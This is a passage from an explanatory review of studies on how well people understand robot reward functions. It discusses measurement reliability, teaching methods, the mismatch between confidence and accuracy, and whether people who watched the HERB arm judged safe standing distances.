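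Two factors could also result from the format of the questions, since people name and rank features in words but see trajectories on a map. Some people are better with words and others with maps, so scores could cluster by format even if everyone had just one kind of knowledge. To check this, researchers could ask about both the weights and the behaviour in each format, for instance by listing the totals for two routes instead of showing them on a map.

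Short tests also make measures look less related than they are. The correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

where reliability runs from 0 to 1 and describes how consistently a test ranks people. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, two tests of exactly the same knowledge would correlate at only 0.59. A six-question prediction test could easily be that unreliable, so a modest correlation with another measure isn't proof that the two measure different things.

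Teaching provides better evidence for the split, because separate kinds of knowledge should be able to improve separately. Lee's comparison fits this. People who received only the weights had the features without the policy, and they predicted worst. Those who learned from demonstrations and tests predicted the delivery robot well as a group, but many got the signs of its weights wrong, so at least some of them seem to have learned the policy without the features.

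Sanneman and Shah originally proposed adding the four scores into one figure. But there are two kinds of alignment, and a single total would hide the difference between a person who knows the weights but plans badly and one who predicts well from a rule of thumb. It's better to report the two kinds of alignment separately.

### Do people know how well they understand?

Confidence ratings would be a very easy way to measure understanding if they tracked accuracy. The strongest agreement was in the study of HERB, where people's ratings of how predictable the robot's actual movement was correlated with their accuracy (r = 0.73). But this isn't surprising, because the ratings included how far the movement "matched what I expected" and the accuracy question asked which movement matched, which is nearly the same question.

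The same people rated their confidence in predicting HERB at 5.76 out of 7. They also agreed that they had become better at predicting it in new situations (5.6 out of 7), although their accuracy didn't improve for the new bottle positions.

In the 2024 experiment by Lee and colleagues, confidence seemed to follow how hard the task was, but not how well people had learned it. People rated their understanding at 3.90 out of 5 for the delivery robot and 3.34 for the skateboard robot, which they also predicted less well. But the three teaching groups gave similar ratings, even though the full programme had cut regret by 43%. For the skateboard robot, people who had tests and corrections but no extra teaching rated their lessons as less usable than people who only watched did. Lee and colleagues suspect that it's frustrating to discover gaps in your understanding and get no help with them.

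Similarly, people in the Monash study who watched the robot's attempts predicted its behaviour more accurately. But they were significantly more certain only in their final predictions of where it would end up, which were right 96% of the time.

A likely reason is that each person in these studies had only one kind of teaching, so they couldn't compare it with another. Everyone in Lee's experiment met both robots. A researcher who compared teaching methods by asking people how well they understood would have missed the improvement in both studies. In Lee's later experiment, the researcher would have ranked the methods in the wrong order, because people given only the weights felt more confident than those taught by demonstrations and tests.

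### From the screen to the room

Most of this evidence comes from people who predicted routes on small maps on a screen, often online and for pay. A person can compare nearly all the sensible routes on such a map by eye, but can't do the same for the movements of a robot arm with seven joints. Participants in the delivery robot experiments also knew which features affected the reward, which a robot's owner may not know. The 2022 experiments on explanations suggest that each additional feature makes the reward harder to understand.

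The rewards were mostly linear too, so people could learn one trade-off at a time and add them up. If the delivery robot were penalized for mud only while the package was clean, someone who had learned the penalty for the first mud cell would wrongly expect the same penalty for the second. How well people predict robots with nonlinear rewards like this is still an open question, and we can't infer it from high scores on linear ones.

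Dragan and Srinivasa brought 16 people into a room with the real HERB robot. They asked each person to stand as close to it as they could while feeling sure that its arm wouldn't hit them when it reached for the bottle. Participants then watched the videos and chose again where to stand. This measures whether people can use what they know, without asking them to pick from a list.

After the videos, people stood about 19 centimetres closer, and 8 of the 16 stood too close. Their average distance was almost exactly the closest safe distance, which, taken alone, would suggest that they had learned how far the arm would swing.

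Where people chose to stand also didn't match the prediction scores from the online experiments. The natural movement had been far easier to predict than the unnatural one, so people who had watched it should have judged the distance better. Yet five of the eight who watched it stood too close, compared with three of the eight who watched the unnatural movement. These groups are far too small to show a real difference between the two movements, but they do show that people who have learned something about a robot can feel safe next to it without yet knowing enough to be safe.
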